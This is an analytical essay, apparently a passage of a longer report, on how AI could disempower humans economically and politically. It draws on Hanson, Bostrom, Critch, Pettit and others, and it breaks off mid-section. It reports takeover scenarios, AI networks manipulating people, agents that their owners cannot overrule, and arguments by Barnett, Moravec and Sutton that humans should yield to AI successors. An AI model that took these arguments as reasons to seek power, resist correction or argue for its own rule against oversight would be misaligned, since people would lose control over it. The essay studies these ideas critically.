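If AI systems were aligned with their users, they could warn people what was happening. A voter could ask her AI how a new law would affect her influence in twenty years and get a better answer than any politician gives today. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include a similar idea, AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and act fast enough to keep up with other AI systems.

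They don't think aligning each system with its designer's intentions would be enough, because every system could do what its own user wanted while society as a whole drifted. For example, given the payoffs above, an honest adviser would correctly tell each government that both would be better off keeping their limits but that its own country would gain by cheating, so the agreement would still fail.

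But good AI advisers could also help governments design inspections, find cheats and negotiate penalties, which is what the agreement lacked. This is a serious objection to the idea that aligned AI does nothing to solve the problem. The objection depends on people getting such advisers before they lose the power to act on the advice, and on the advisers working for them rather than for the companies that made them.

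### Service or irrelevance?

Kulveit and colleagues compare people at the end of this process to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they can't understand. But a farmer feeds cattle because he can sell them, and in an economy with no use for people, nobody would earn anything by feeding them. So the stories by Critch, and by Critch and Tsimerman, end with people dying, not working. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and goes extinct as a result. That is one researcher's judgement, and his stories describe how this could happen but don't show that it is likely.

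Servitude requires somebody to want human work, but gradual disempowerment happens because fewer and fewer employers want it. People would therefore usually become dependent on a government or an owner for as long as it chose to provide for them, and irrelevant if it stopped.

Humans might serve AI for a period before it replaces them, because it is unlikely to replace everyone at once. Drago and Laine expect AI to take over office work first, and manual work only once robots improve. Software might then replace most officials, analysts and managers while couriers and builders are still human. Those workers could still strike, but the government would depend less on their taxes and might have less reason to take their side.

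In the fastest version of Critch's story, AI-run organisations hire about 100,000 carpenters to build free houses with the help of robots. The carpenters serve artificial persons, though for pay, and robots start to replace them within about six months.

People might remain useful for longer in culture. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that networks of AI systems could draw people into ideological battles they barely understand and exploit their energy for the systems' own goals. Someone who spent her evenings spreading a message for such a network would serve it without a contract or a wage, and might believe the cause was her own. Recruiting her would be useful to the network only while human opinions still affected what happened.

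## Could humans live as owners in an economy of artificial minds?

People who lose their work to AI could still live well if they own the companies that replaced them. A courier, for example, would stop delivering parcels and receive dividends from the company whose robots took over her round. Artificial minds would then work for people, the reverse of the feared outcome. The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed picture of such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016).

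An em, short for emulation, is a software copy of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain, record its cells' features and connections, and run a model of it on a computer. A good enough em would respond much as the original person would, so it could hold a conversation or do that person's job. Nobody can make one yet. Hanson guessed that the first would arrive within about a century, and he used standard economics and social science to work out what would follow.

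### Why copying makes ems poor

A copy of an em starts with all the skills and memories of the original, so nobody has to train it. Suppose the hardware, energy and cooling for an em accountant cost $1 an hour and clients pay $50. At that price, each new copy makes a profit of $49 an hour, so people keep making copies. The copies compete for clients, and the price of accounting falls until another copy would barely cover its costs.

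The original accountant could try to keep the price up by refusing to be copied, but that would fail as soon as an equally good accountant agreed to it. Hanson therefore expects wages to collapse once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds. Almost all wages would then be at most about four times the cost of running an em, so the accountant would earn no more than about $4 an hour. Most ems would be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the work.

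Governments could keep wages up by limiting the number of copies, but Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. He also notes that people could enslave ems, though this would bring little profit when free ems worked for such low wages. Domar's theory of serfdom likewise implies that enslaving human workers brings little profit when free labor is cheap.

### An economy that doubles every month

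In today's economy, extra machines are little use without people to run them. Factories that made hardware for ems could produce workers as fast as they produce machines, so a shortage of workers would no longer slow growth. The introduction to *The Age of Em* estimates that the economy would double every month or so, perhaps faster. After a year of monthly doublings, it would be about 4,000 times its original size.

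Hanson gets this number partly from the time factories now take to duplicate their own mass and partly from history, since growth sped up with farming and again with industry. A post on Econlib (2016) objected that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which he doesn't have. The objection is right about the number, because two past accelerations are a weak basis for predicting a third, and mines and power stations would have to expand as fast as the factories. But growth could be far slower than Hanson expects and still be many times faster than it is now.

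### Office work at a thousand times human speed

Most ems would work and play in virtual reality, without hunger, illness or pain, while the computers that ran them filled a few tall, hot cities. They would work for at least half their waking hours and earn barely enough to keep running. Hanson points out that almost all humans lived at subsistence level until a few hundred years ago, as did nearly every animal that ever lived. Another Econlib (2016) post replied that no parent would feel better about a child's future after hearing this. Hanson's better argument is that the people copied most would be workaholics who love their jobs, and that most ems would remember agreeing to the work before they were copied.

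The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed. A typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so it would live through nearly three years in a day. At any moment, most ems would be "spurs", copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks ems would see a spur's end as a choice not to remember the task, rather than as death.

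All the copies of one human would form a clan, which would regulate its members and be legally liable for what they did. One vote per em would work badly when some ems ran a million times faster than others, so Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. Cities might also use decision markets, in which speculators bet on the results of each proposed policy and the government looks at the prices before choosing. Hanson expects less democracy than today and stronger rulers, since a ruler could think faster than its subjects and put copies of itself in the most sensitive posts.

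### Retired humans

Humans could not compete with workers like these. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says all humans would have to retire quickly, but that together they would be rich and get richer fast. They would live off their investments, far from the em cities. Their share of the world's wealth would fall while their total wealth kept rising.

A very small investment could be enough to live on. If someone had $1,000 in an economy that doubled every month, and her return matched its growth, she would have about $4 million after a year, but someone who started with nothing would still have nothing. Hanson advised making sure well in advance that everyone has assets or insurance, because the whole change might take only five years.

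Hanson thinks ems would have a reason not to rob retired humans, even though they could. Ems' minds become less flexible with age, so they too retire, running at slow speeds and living on their savings. The courts and contracts that protected those savings could also protect human savings. He compares humans in this world to today's pensioners, whom working people rarely kill or rob.

Supervising the investments would be much harder than owning them. If a human took a month to study a company's accounts and vote on its plans, a typical em manager would have lived through 83 years in that time. Humans would still be the legal owners, but in practice they would be trusting managers they had no time to check.

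### What carries over to other kinds of AI

Hanson assumed that ordinary AI software would be less than halfway to human abilities when the first ems arrived. Language models have since come much closer to human abilities than brain emulation has, so it matters which of his conclusions depend on ems.

The argument about wages requires only that workers be cheap to copy. Barnett's forecast for Epoch AI that wages could fall below subsistence relies on the same condition. The argument for faster growth also applies, since it depends on workers being made in factories and not on what kind of mind they have.

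But if an AI system is legally someone's property, its owner receives everything it earns. That makes it easier for humans to live as owners than it would be among ems that have their own savings.

Hanson's reasons for expecting ems to leave humans alone apply much less well to other kinds of AI. He expects ems to feel grateful to humans, though not to respect them, because they would remember being human. Another kind of AI need not have such memories. It might also never retire, and so have no savings for the courts to protect.

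### Moravec's pensioners

In his 1999 book *Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future in which robots take over companies completely, including the management. Governments tax the companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age until the pensions support most people.

A courier with no savings would be better off under this arrangement than under Hanson's, because she would receive a pension whether or not she owned anything. But she would be a dependant rather than an owner, with no shares to sell if the pension stopped and no influence over the companies except her vote on how much to tax them.

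The companies would also have to keep paying their taxes. Moravec wanted to build obedience to the law into their basic design, as Asimov had imagined for robots. But he expected some companies to move into space, where they could escape these restrictions and develop in their own way. Tax revenue from those companies would then depend on how much Earth's governments could still collect.

### Bostrom's economy with nobody in it

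In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a rich economy in which no one is conscious, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". It could develop from the same competition that makes ems poor. An em accountant has a taste for music and memories of childhood, which use computing power but don't improve the accounts. To cut costs, a firm might keep only the parts of the mind that do arithmetic and use specialised programs for language and judgement. If consciousness depends on how a whole mind fits together, a long series of such savings could eliminate it. Output would rise at every step, so the loss would not show up in company accounts.

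Hanson thinks ems (emulations of human brains) would probably keep the major human capacities, because minds are too complex to redesign easily. That is some reassurance that ems would stay conscious, but it doesn't apply to AI that engineers build from scratch, which may never have been conscious, and nobody knows how to tell whether it is.

Humans who still owned the companies would be conscious and would enjoy what the companies made. So Bostrom's extreme case requires both that the workers be unconscious and that the humans have died out, whether from violence or from losing the property that supported them.

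### The case that ownership is enough

Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues that companies run by superintelligent machines would mostly behave well. Companies already don't care about people, yet most obey the law and make useful products. The first superintelligent machines would need expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, so they would have to earn money, and would do so by selling things people want. The essay presents machines that run governments as a greater worry, because a government can change the law.

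High running costs would give machines a reason to serve people only while people were their best customers. The essay itself says that machines would have a motive to cater to humans "at least for a while". If machines became cheap to run, or could earn enough by trading with one another, they would have less reason to please people.

Another argument is that AI systems that owned property would want courts to protect it. An AI that owned a factory, for example, would put that factory at risk if it helped to destroy property law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* attributes a version of this argument to Guive Assadi, who suggests giving AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system. The argument resembles Hanson's about retired ems.

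Mowshowitz isn't convinced, because AI systems could agree to take human property while respecting one another's. Governments have often done this to wealthy minorities. In 1972, for example, Uganda's government expelled most of the country's Asian population and handed out their businesses. Courts that generally protect property may not protect a group that has money but no power.

If property remained secure, people could become very rich even with a tiny share of the economy. If their share of all wealth fell from 90% to 1% while total wealth grew 10,000 times, they would still be over 100 times richer. Ben Thompson goes further in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* and asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material desires are met. It might not matter for comfort, but people who own nothing depend on the owners to keep providing, while a shareholder has a claim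 she can sell or enforce in court.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Humans could start out with nearly all the wealth and still lose it. Beren, an AI researcher who blogs under that name, compares humans who own the AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics, and seemed ideally placed to provide the enormous investment that factories and railways needed. Yet within one or two centuries they were minor players at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

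Part of Beren's explanation is that capital had mostly been farmland, while the new fortunes came from factories, mines and railways. Landowners could in theory have sold their estates and bought a share of every new business, but many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Start-ups today are similarly hard to buy into, since no fund owns a share of all of them.

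Landowners also didn't know what the new businesses were worth. They knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer almost everything he produced beyond his own needs. But a factory owner knew far better than they did what his site would earn, so they couldn't charge him nearly all of it, and he kept the rest. Beren thinks AI systems would likewise understand their businesses much better than human investors do, and would keep some of the gains.

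Even small losses to newcomers add up. In Beren's example, the original owners lose 1% of the value to newcomers in each round of growth, and after 69 rounds they have half of the total. He suspects the real loss is over half per round, which would leave them with less than 1% after seven rounds.

That calculation treats old wealth as disappearing in each round. Suppose instead that the economy doubles in each round, and that humans keep what they have but capture only half of their proportional share of the new wealth. Their share then falls by a quarter with each doubling, and drops below 1% after 17 doublings. That would take roughly 400 years at today's growth rate of about 3% a year, and less than a year and a half in Hanson's economy.

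Beren predicts the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, rather than poverty. A company's managers know more about it than its shareholders do and care more about any one decision. If the managers were AI systems that worked faster and understood more than their investors, people could lose control of their companies long before they lost their shares.

The comparison is weak in one respect, however, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people, who could own factories, and not to the steam engines, which never owned anything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that in a fully automated economy the entrepreneurs would be capital, which people would own and pass down to their children. A brilliant company founded by an AI would then enrich whoever owned the AI, and old fortunes would last longer than ever.

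Beren's prediction depends on AI systems being able to keep what they earn. The law mostly prevents that today, but a founder who stops supervising an AI-run company may leave the AI in control of the money anyway. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects the human share of capital to fall to zero, and Mowshowitz agrees. Ben Thompson also finds it odd to imagine that AI with fantastic abilities would still obey the property laws of 2025. If they are right, no human family will inherit the AI economy.

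### Humans who spend and AIs that save

AI systems could become richer than human owners by spending a smaller fraction of their wealth, without cheating or outsmarting them. Suppose humans own nine times as much as AI systems do, and both earn the same return. If humans spend a larger fraction of their wealth each year, and the difference is *g*, then after *t* years the ratio of human to AI wealth is 9*e*^(−*gt*). The two are equal when *t* = ln(9)/*g*, or about 2.2/*g*. This takes about 110 years if *g* is 2% and 22 years if it is 10%.

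The rate of return doesn't affect these dates, but it determines how wealthy people will be by then. The table assumes that everyone earns 5% a year and that AI systems spend 1%.

| | Humans spend 3% a year | Humans spend 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AIs own as much as humans | 110 | 22 |
| Human wealth by then | 9 times what it was | About a quarter of what it was |

In the middle column, people get steadily richer but lose their majority share of total wealth. After another 110 years they have 81 times their original wealth but own only a tenth of everything. In the right-hand column they are spending down their capital. A higher return would prevent this, since at 20% a year they could spend 11% and still be seven times richer after 22 years.

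An AI might well spend less than a human. It would have to pay for electricity and computing power, but those are business costs if the computing earns a profit, and it would have no children to raise. It might also be a better investor. If an AI's annual return were two percentage points higher than humans' return, the effect on their relative wealth would be about the same as if humans spent an extra 2% of their wealth each year.

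Humans could try to match this thrift. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending too fast. Spending slowly is easy for a billionaire, but a household with $100,000 that spent only 1% of it a year would have to live on $1,000.

Large families would also dilute human wealth, so people could own something and still be poor. If the population doubled every generation, a family's fortune would have to double too for each heir to be as rich as her parents, and no economy can keep growing forever. *Superintelligence 18*, an instalment of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his warning that where many AI systems compete, biological humans might lead "poor and meager lives".

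### Which humans would own the AI economy?

Shares belong to particular people rather than to humanity as a whole, and most people own very few. Trammell and Patel report how American households' holdings of publicly traded shares were divided in 2023. The table also shows what each group would receive if automation made those shares pay an average of $1 million a year per household.

| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock | Average income per household |
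|---|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% | $54 million |
| Next 9% | 39% | About $4.3 million |
| Next 40% | 6% | $150,000 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | $20,000 |

The average for the bottom half is misleading because 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022, and many of them would get nothing.

Poorer households with any wealth often hold it in their homes, which would be a bad investment in an automated economy. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the house's value therefore comes from the building or from being near other people, neither of which a robot factory would need.

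The best investments might not be open to ordinary savers either. Many AI companies are private, and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising, because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology.

Trammell and Patel connect this to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists disagreed, arguing that extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel think the critics were right about the past. But if robots could work without people, they argue, this would no longer limit inequality, and the patient rich would keep pulling ahead.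 A family that lost its shares could never recover, since it would have no wages from which to save.

Poor countries would also find it harder to catch up with rich ones. They have been catching up mainly by importing equipment and putting their workers to better use, which would no longer help if workers had little value. Some could sell natural resources, but these account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of them.

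Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would ever fall to zero. That would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or that capital keep earning enough to attract new investment however much of it there is. He finds it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70% and then stop.

Albrecht also points out that fast progress costs investors money because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, so an investor who wants a 5% return must earn 35% on the price of the chips. Much of what looks like a high return may therefore only replace worn-out or outdated equipment, which matters to anyone who hopes to live on a small holding.

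Albrecht's objection makes extreme inequality less certain, but people who own no shares could still be badly off. If capital took 70% of all income and human work earned the rest, they would depend on wages, which might be too low to live on. Mowshowitz thinks the inequality itself would be tolerable if the political system were stable, and he would happily accept a life of great wealth while someone else owned a galaxy. But the very rich could undermine that stability by buying political power.

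### Serving a few people through artificial persons

Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks the fear of AI masters distracts people from the risk of human ones. He retells a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States, and suggests that the yogurt stands for the elite that controls AI. He wants people to ask whether humans control the AI and, if so, who controls those humans.

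In Carvalho's scenario, the most advanced AI requires so much money and secret knowledge that only a few companies can build it. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals exempt those companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up businesses in energy, transport and other industries, and become part of the security state. They could then punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI. Like Drago and Laine, Carvalho fears that an elite that no longer needed other people would stop looking after them, and he adds that it might see no reason for them to exist. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. This concentration of power also depends on rivals being unable to catch up cheaply.

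Suppose one family owns the companies that own the courier's flat and warehouse, as well as every other employer in the region, and an AI agent manages them all. The courier never meets the family, but she serves them, because the profits pay for their plans and the agent only acts on their behalf.

A few owners would have a use for human servants only if machines couldn't replace them or if the owners liked having people around. That preference could last indefinitely, but it wouldn't create many jobs. If 1,000 owners each kept 10,000 servants, they would employ ten million people, or about one in 800 of those now alive. Nearly everyone else would be a dependant or of no economic use.

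Stiefenhofer's *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) shows how easily serving AI can be confused with serving its owners. He describes AGI as both a worker and an owner, but also warns that power will go to whoever controls its infrastructure. He proposes measuring the shift with an index, the share of all income that goes to AI labour and AI-owned capital. An index of 70% would not show whether AI systems were keeping that money or passing it on to human shareholders.

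The index also has a technical problem. In the paper's simplest model, it depends only on fixed weights for each kind of labour and capital, so it can't track a gradual change in power unless those weights change. For example, with weights of 0.3 for human labour, 0.3 for AI labour and 0.2 for each kind of capital, the index is 50% whether there are a thousand AI workers or a billion.

It matters whether the masters are human or AI, because people can put pressure on human owners. Owners quarrel with one another, care what their neighbours think and can go to prison. A court can order the family to replace its agent, and the family can comply. Carvalho warns that rule by such owners may be little better than a catastrophe caused by AI, and robot guards would protect them from much of this pressure. But the courier would at least know whom to petition, and the owners would understand her request.

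The family could also lose control of the agent while still owning the companies. The courier would then be serving the agent's purposes, and perhaps no one would notice until a family member tried to overrule the agent and failed.

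## Would serving artificial persons be wrong?

Suppose an AI agent that nobody can overrule runs the courier's company, owns her flat and governs her region, and does all of it well. She earns twice what she used to, works shorter hours and sees a better doctor. The agent has never punished anybody for complaining. But it controls every other employer she could reach, so she can't leave. This is harder to condemn than most forms of servitude because it involves neither cruelty nor poverty.

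### Depending on a kind master

Republican philosophers (the name comes from the Roman republic, not the American party) think the courier is still unfree. The Romans considered a slave unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a modern version of this view. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices more or less at will, even if that power is never used. Interfering means removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these.

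Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but decides to allow it. The worker can speak out, but only with the employer's permission. In Prospect's interview *Just Freedom*, he says that nobody is free under another's will, "even if that other person is really nice to you".

Pettit is concerned with power over basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, speaking, associating with others and making contracts, rather than with trivial powers. He also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they are secure enough to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The courier fails it because the agent could evict her, stop her pay or mislead her about jobs elsewhere.

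The philosopher Niko Kolodny objected in 2023 that this makes domination inescapable, since other people could always band together against anyone. Pettit replies that already having a power is different from possibly acquiring one. So the agent that owns the courier's flat already dominates her, but a superintelligence that a laboratory might build in ten years does not yet dominate anyone.

Engineers cannot yet prove that an AI would never harm the person serving it, but suppose they could. If the proof depended on limits that people maintained, those people would be a check on the AI. If it depended only on the AI's present character, and the AI could rewrite itself, the person would still be at its mercy. Republican theory has no obvious answer to the case of an AI that could never want to harm her and that nobody could alter, because such an AI might not have a power to interfere at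 will in any meaningful sense.

### Is the wrong about power or rank?

Kolodny thinks slavery and caste are wrong mainly because they place one person beneath another in a hierarchy. He holds that only individual, natural persons can stand above someone in this way. Pettit objects that on this account a master's attitude can be enough to remove the wrong. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If rank were the whole problem, he could solve it by being entirely well-meaning and regretting his power, without any change in the law.

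Kolodny's view has an odd consequence for the courier. If a family owned the AI, she would rank below the family, but if nobody owned it, she would rank below no natural person and so would have less to complain about. One could reply that Kolodny was thinking of states and other collective bodies, and that an AI that talks to her every morning is more like an individual. But even if the AI can't outrank her, it can take away her home, so the complaint about power seems more basic.

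### If only outcomes count

Someone who thinks that only people's welfare matters would see the kind agent as an improvement. On this view, refusing its rule would be wrong if that left people poorer and sicker, and the agent's power matters only because the agent might misuse it.

That can still be a strong reason to object. Suppose life is worth 90 a year under the agent and 60 under human managers. If there is a 1% chance at the end of each year that the agent will become permanently cruel, making life worth nothing, the expected average over a century is about 57 a year, so people would do better under the less competent humans. Even someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has reason to want a way of removing the agent, unless it is extremely reliable.

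### Making one's own laws

People may also want to govern themselves, even if an AI would govern them better. Pettit describes three powers through which a state can dominate its citizens. It can stop them from leaving, treat some of them worse than others, or choose whatever laws it likes for everyone. A kind AI ruler might give up the first two powers by opening the borders and treating like cases alike, but it would still choose the laws.

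Pettit's remedy is popular control, through elections and through challenges in the courts, in the media and on the streets. His test is whether a citizen who loses out, for example because the government builds a prison near her house, has good reason to think it was just tough luck. The test is for a system of control that citizens share, so an AI ruler could not pass it just by being impartial, even if human ministers would be more likely to favor their friends.

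Equality alone doesn't explain what people would lose under an AI ruler, because a ruler that gave nobody any influence over political decisions would still be giving everyone the same opportunity. A defender of self-government therefore has to say that people should have some real influence, partly so that they can correct a ruler's mistaken idea of what is good for them. Each voter in an electorate of 50 million has almost no influence, as a sceptic might object, but voters together can remove a government, and they couldn't remove the AI ruler.

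### Would a human-owned company be any better?

The argument from self-government applies mostly to AI rulers, since few workers elect their managers today. The argument from domination also applies to employers, including human ones. If a human family owned the courier's flat and every workplace within her reach, and no law restrained them, they would dominate her just as the agent does.

The law can protect workers in either case. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. Employment law and the right to strike limit what an employer can do, and welfare payments help stop employers from exploiting a worker's need. A courier who has these protections and an AI manager would be freer than a courier who lacks them and works in a town owned by a kind family. A superintelligent master poses a special danger because courts might be unable to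 enforce the law against it.

### Do humans have a special claim to rule?

Barnett, who forecast that AI could push wages below subsistence, doesn't think a loss of human power is wrong in itself. He distinguishes a violent loss, in which AI systems kill or rob people, from a peaceful one, in which humans keep their lives, property and rights but have an ever smaller share of wealth and influence. People are happy for a child to grow up, gain an adult's freedoms and perhaps become powerful. Barnett asks why they should refuse this to an AI with an equally sophisticated mind merely because it isn't biological. (He also thinks legal freedoms would make AI safer, which is a separate argument.)

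Barnett imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to exist entirely for their benefit, and who rewrite any wishes the child develops of its own. Most people would be horrified, but Barnett thinks many researchers want something close to this for AI. He accepts that caution is sensible for now, because people know far more about how children turn out than about how AI systems will.

Moravec went further and thought people should give future robots, which he called humanity's "mind children", every advantage, then step aside once humans had nothing left to contribute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of AI that learns by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it.

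The comparison with children supports equal standing for AI, but not AI rule. A grown child is one citizen among many, bound by the same laws as her parents. If she became so powerful that no court could restrain her, a republican would object, however well her parents had raised her. Barnett's peaceful scenario also depends on AI systems continuing to respect human rights after humans can no longer enforce them.

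Another reply is that the successors might not be conscious. Humanity would then have stepped aside for the sort of economy Bostrom feared, rich but with nobody to enjoy it. Barnett answers that consciousness seems widespread among animals, so it probably does something useful and may arise in AI that behaves similarly. He is also inclined to think that meaningful preferences are enough for a being to matter.

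According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), there is no sign of a coming consensus about whether AI systems can be sentient. The paper looks for a basis for their moral standing that doesn't depend on the answer. This is a reasonable basis for treating existing AI systems decently, because people lose little by being considerate to a machine that feels nothing. It is a much weaker basis for letting AI succeed humanity, because if that turned out to be a mistake, people might never be able to reverse it.

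### Minds with stronger claims than humans

Even a fair division of resources could go badly for humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Like Hanson's ems, a digital mind might be very fast and cheap to run, and its designers might also leave out boredom and pain. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom also consider "super-patients", whose interests would count for more because of their higher moral status, but note that many people doubt such beings are possible.

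A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would have to give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful to them. Until then, the same reasoning could require humans to keep working. So a theory that excuses the kind master could also require humans to serve a harsh one, if that master enjoyed the results enough.

Ordinary political principles also cause problems when applied to digital minds. Suppose a government divides 1 billion a month equally among a million people, so each receives 1,000. If 99 million digital minds qualify for the same payment, everybody gets 10. That may be enough for a mind that costs 8 a month to run, but a human living on it would starve. With one vote each, the digital minds would also have 99% of the votes.

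*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the original paper seems to confuse the problem of one mind that benefits enormously with that of a great many minds that together outweigh humans, and that the two need different solutions. Limits on copying would help with the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies herself might have to share her vote with the copies or put up money for their upkeep. Such rules needn't discriminate against AI, because people would surely want them for humans too if humans could duplicate themselves. But they wouldn't address a single mind that gained a million times more than a human from the same energy.

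Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By utilitarian standards, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and humans could still be very rich if the economy grew enough. The arrangement would be hard to maintain once digital minds were far more numerous and capable than humans. One proposal is to ensure that most of the digital minds we create want to uphold it, but designing a mind's desires for our own benefit may be wrong.

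### AI as the servant

The same question arises about AI systems that serve humans. A company is a person only in law, so nobody wrongs it by making it work. An AI system might also be a person in the moral sense, with interests that matter for their own sake.

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people should avoid creating this problem. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. She wants manufacturers to make robots easy to replace and to back up their memories, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human rather than a robot from a fire. In *Clones Should Not Be Slaves* (2015), she explained that she had assumed humans cannot be slaves and had meant to stress that robots aren't human. She also thinks it would be wrong to build robots that people were obliged to treat as persons.

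In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends building artificial persons to serve humans. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic" that can make a person of any design, in flesh or metal. He sees nothing wrong with using it to make an ordinary person, or one with an unusual love of mathematics, or one who loves helping others. He then asks why it would be wrong to make one who loves doing laundry. Humans did not choose the basic desires evolution gave them, and evolution could in principle have produced a person who loves laundry. Petersen argues that if that person would be free, an identical one made by the machine would be too.

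Petersen considers the objection that this would be a poor sort of life. He replies that the launderer would otherwise not exist, and that adding a worthwhile life to the world isn't wrong merely because better lives are possible. He also thinks the servants would have claims on their makers. People would have to let a launderer stop if it reasoned itself out of its love of laundry, and dirty some clothes for it if fashion turned to nudity and the laundry ran out. Even so, Petersen admits that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about the idea.

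In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators. They think that if an AI deserves as much moral consideration as a human, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the designers' own.

Petersen's argument looks much less attractive when the master is an AI. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a person is made of flesh or metal, so his argument would also allow an AI to use the Person-o-Matic to make human couriers who loved delivering its parcels. They would be free to stop, but he allows that a servant might be about as unlikely to give up its work as a human is to give up food and sex. Anyone who finds this monstrous has a reason to doubt that the launderer's contentment is enough to make its service acceptable.

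AI systems differ from children in relevant ways. Shulman and Bostrom observe that programmers may have to give an AI some preferences, since it has no obvious natural ones to leave alone. An AI might also have no suppressed wishes that conflict with its work. These differences make designing an AI's desires easier to defend, but they don't justify choosing whichever desires suit the designer.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that aligning AI systems could easily involve mistreating any that merit moral consideration. The training that protects the courier from an AI master could therefore wrong the AI. Bryson's solution of not building such systems would avoid the conflict, but only if developers could tell which systems merit moral consideration, and they currently can't.

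### Which principles condemn both kinds of service?

The table compares a courier who can't leave a kind AI master to an AI with moral status that can't leave a kind human owner.

| Principle | Human serving AI | AI serving a human |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should live at another's mercy | Wrong | Wrong |
| Those who live under laws should help to make them | Wrong if the AI governs | Wrong if the AI is capable of taking part |
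| Only welfare counts | Acceptable if it makes life better overall | Acceptable if it makes life better overall |
| Nobody should rank below another natural person | Wrong only if humans stand behind the AI | Doesn't apply |
| Nobody should design a person to be servile | Wrong only if the AI designed her | Wrong if humans designed it that way |
| Humans come first | Wrong | Acceptable |

Only the last principle rules out AI masters but allows AI servants in every case. Ordinary practice lends it some support, since states do much more for their own citizens than for needier foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other human groups. They add that if community membership is what counts, AI systems that work in a community's factories and advise its officials may be members too. Someone who wants AI servants but no AI masters therefore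 has to defend human privilege or make sure that the servants cannot be wronged.

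## Which laws and institutions could prevent human servitude?

One way to have AI servants without wronging them is to build AI that cannot feel anything. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) recommends this, along with denying AI every form of legal personhood. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. By contrast, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, because they think this would make people safer.

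### Refusing AI every kind of personhood

Hoel and Aguirre accept that an entity could deserve rights by its nature, as humans do, but only if it is a single, lasting subject of good and bad experiences. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Even if the networks are conscious, Hoel and Aguirre think their consciousness is the wrong kind for such rights, partly because leading AI systems increasingly work as swarms.

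The law also grants personhood for convenience, as it does to companies, and this is the more likely route to an AI employer. Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that companies have gained many rights over the centuries, and that an AI running a company could use all of them. For example, American companies may spend money to influence elections, so an AI in charge of one could too. He expects AI to gain further rights, because people sympathise more readily with a chatbot than with a company, and a chatbot can argue for its own rights.

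Hoel and Aguirre would require a human to control every AI system. They also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be understandable in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. If an agent withheld a courier's wages, for example, a judge could find out who controlled it and why it hadn't paid her. Developers would also switch to "qualiaphobic" networks, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. It would then be consistent to deny rights to AI, if developers could identify such networks.

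### Giving AI the right to trade

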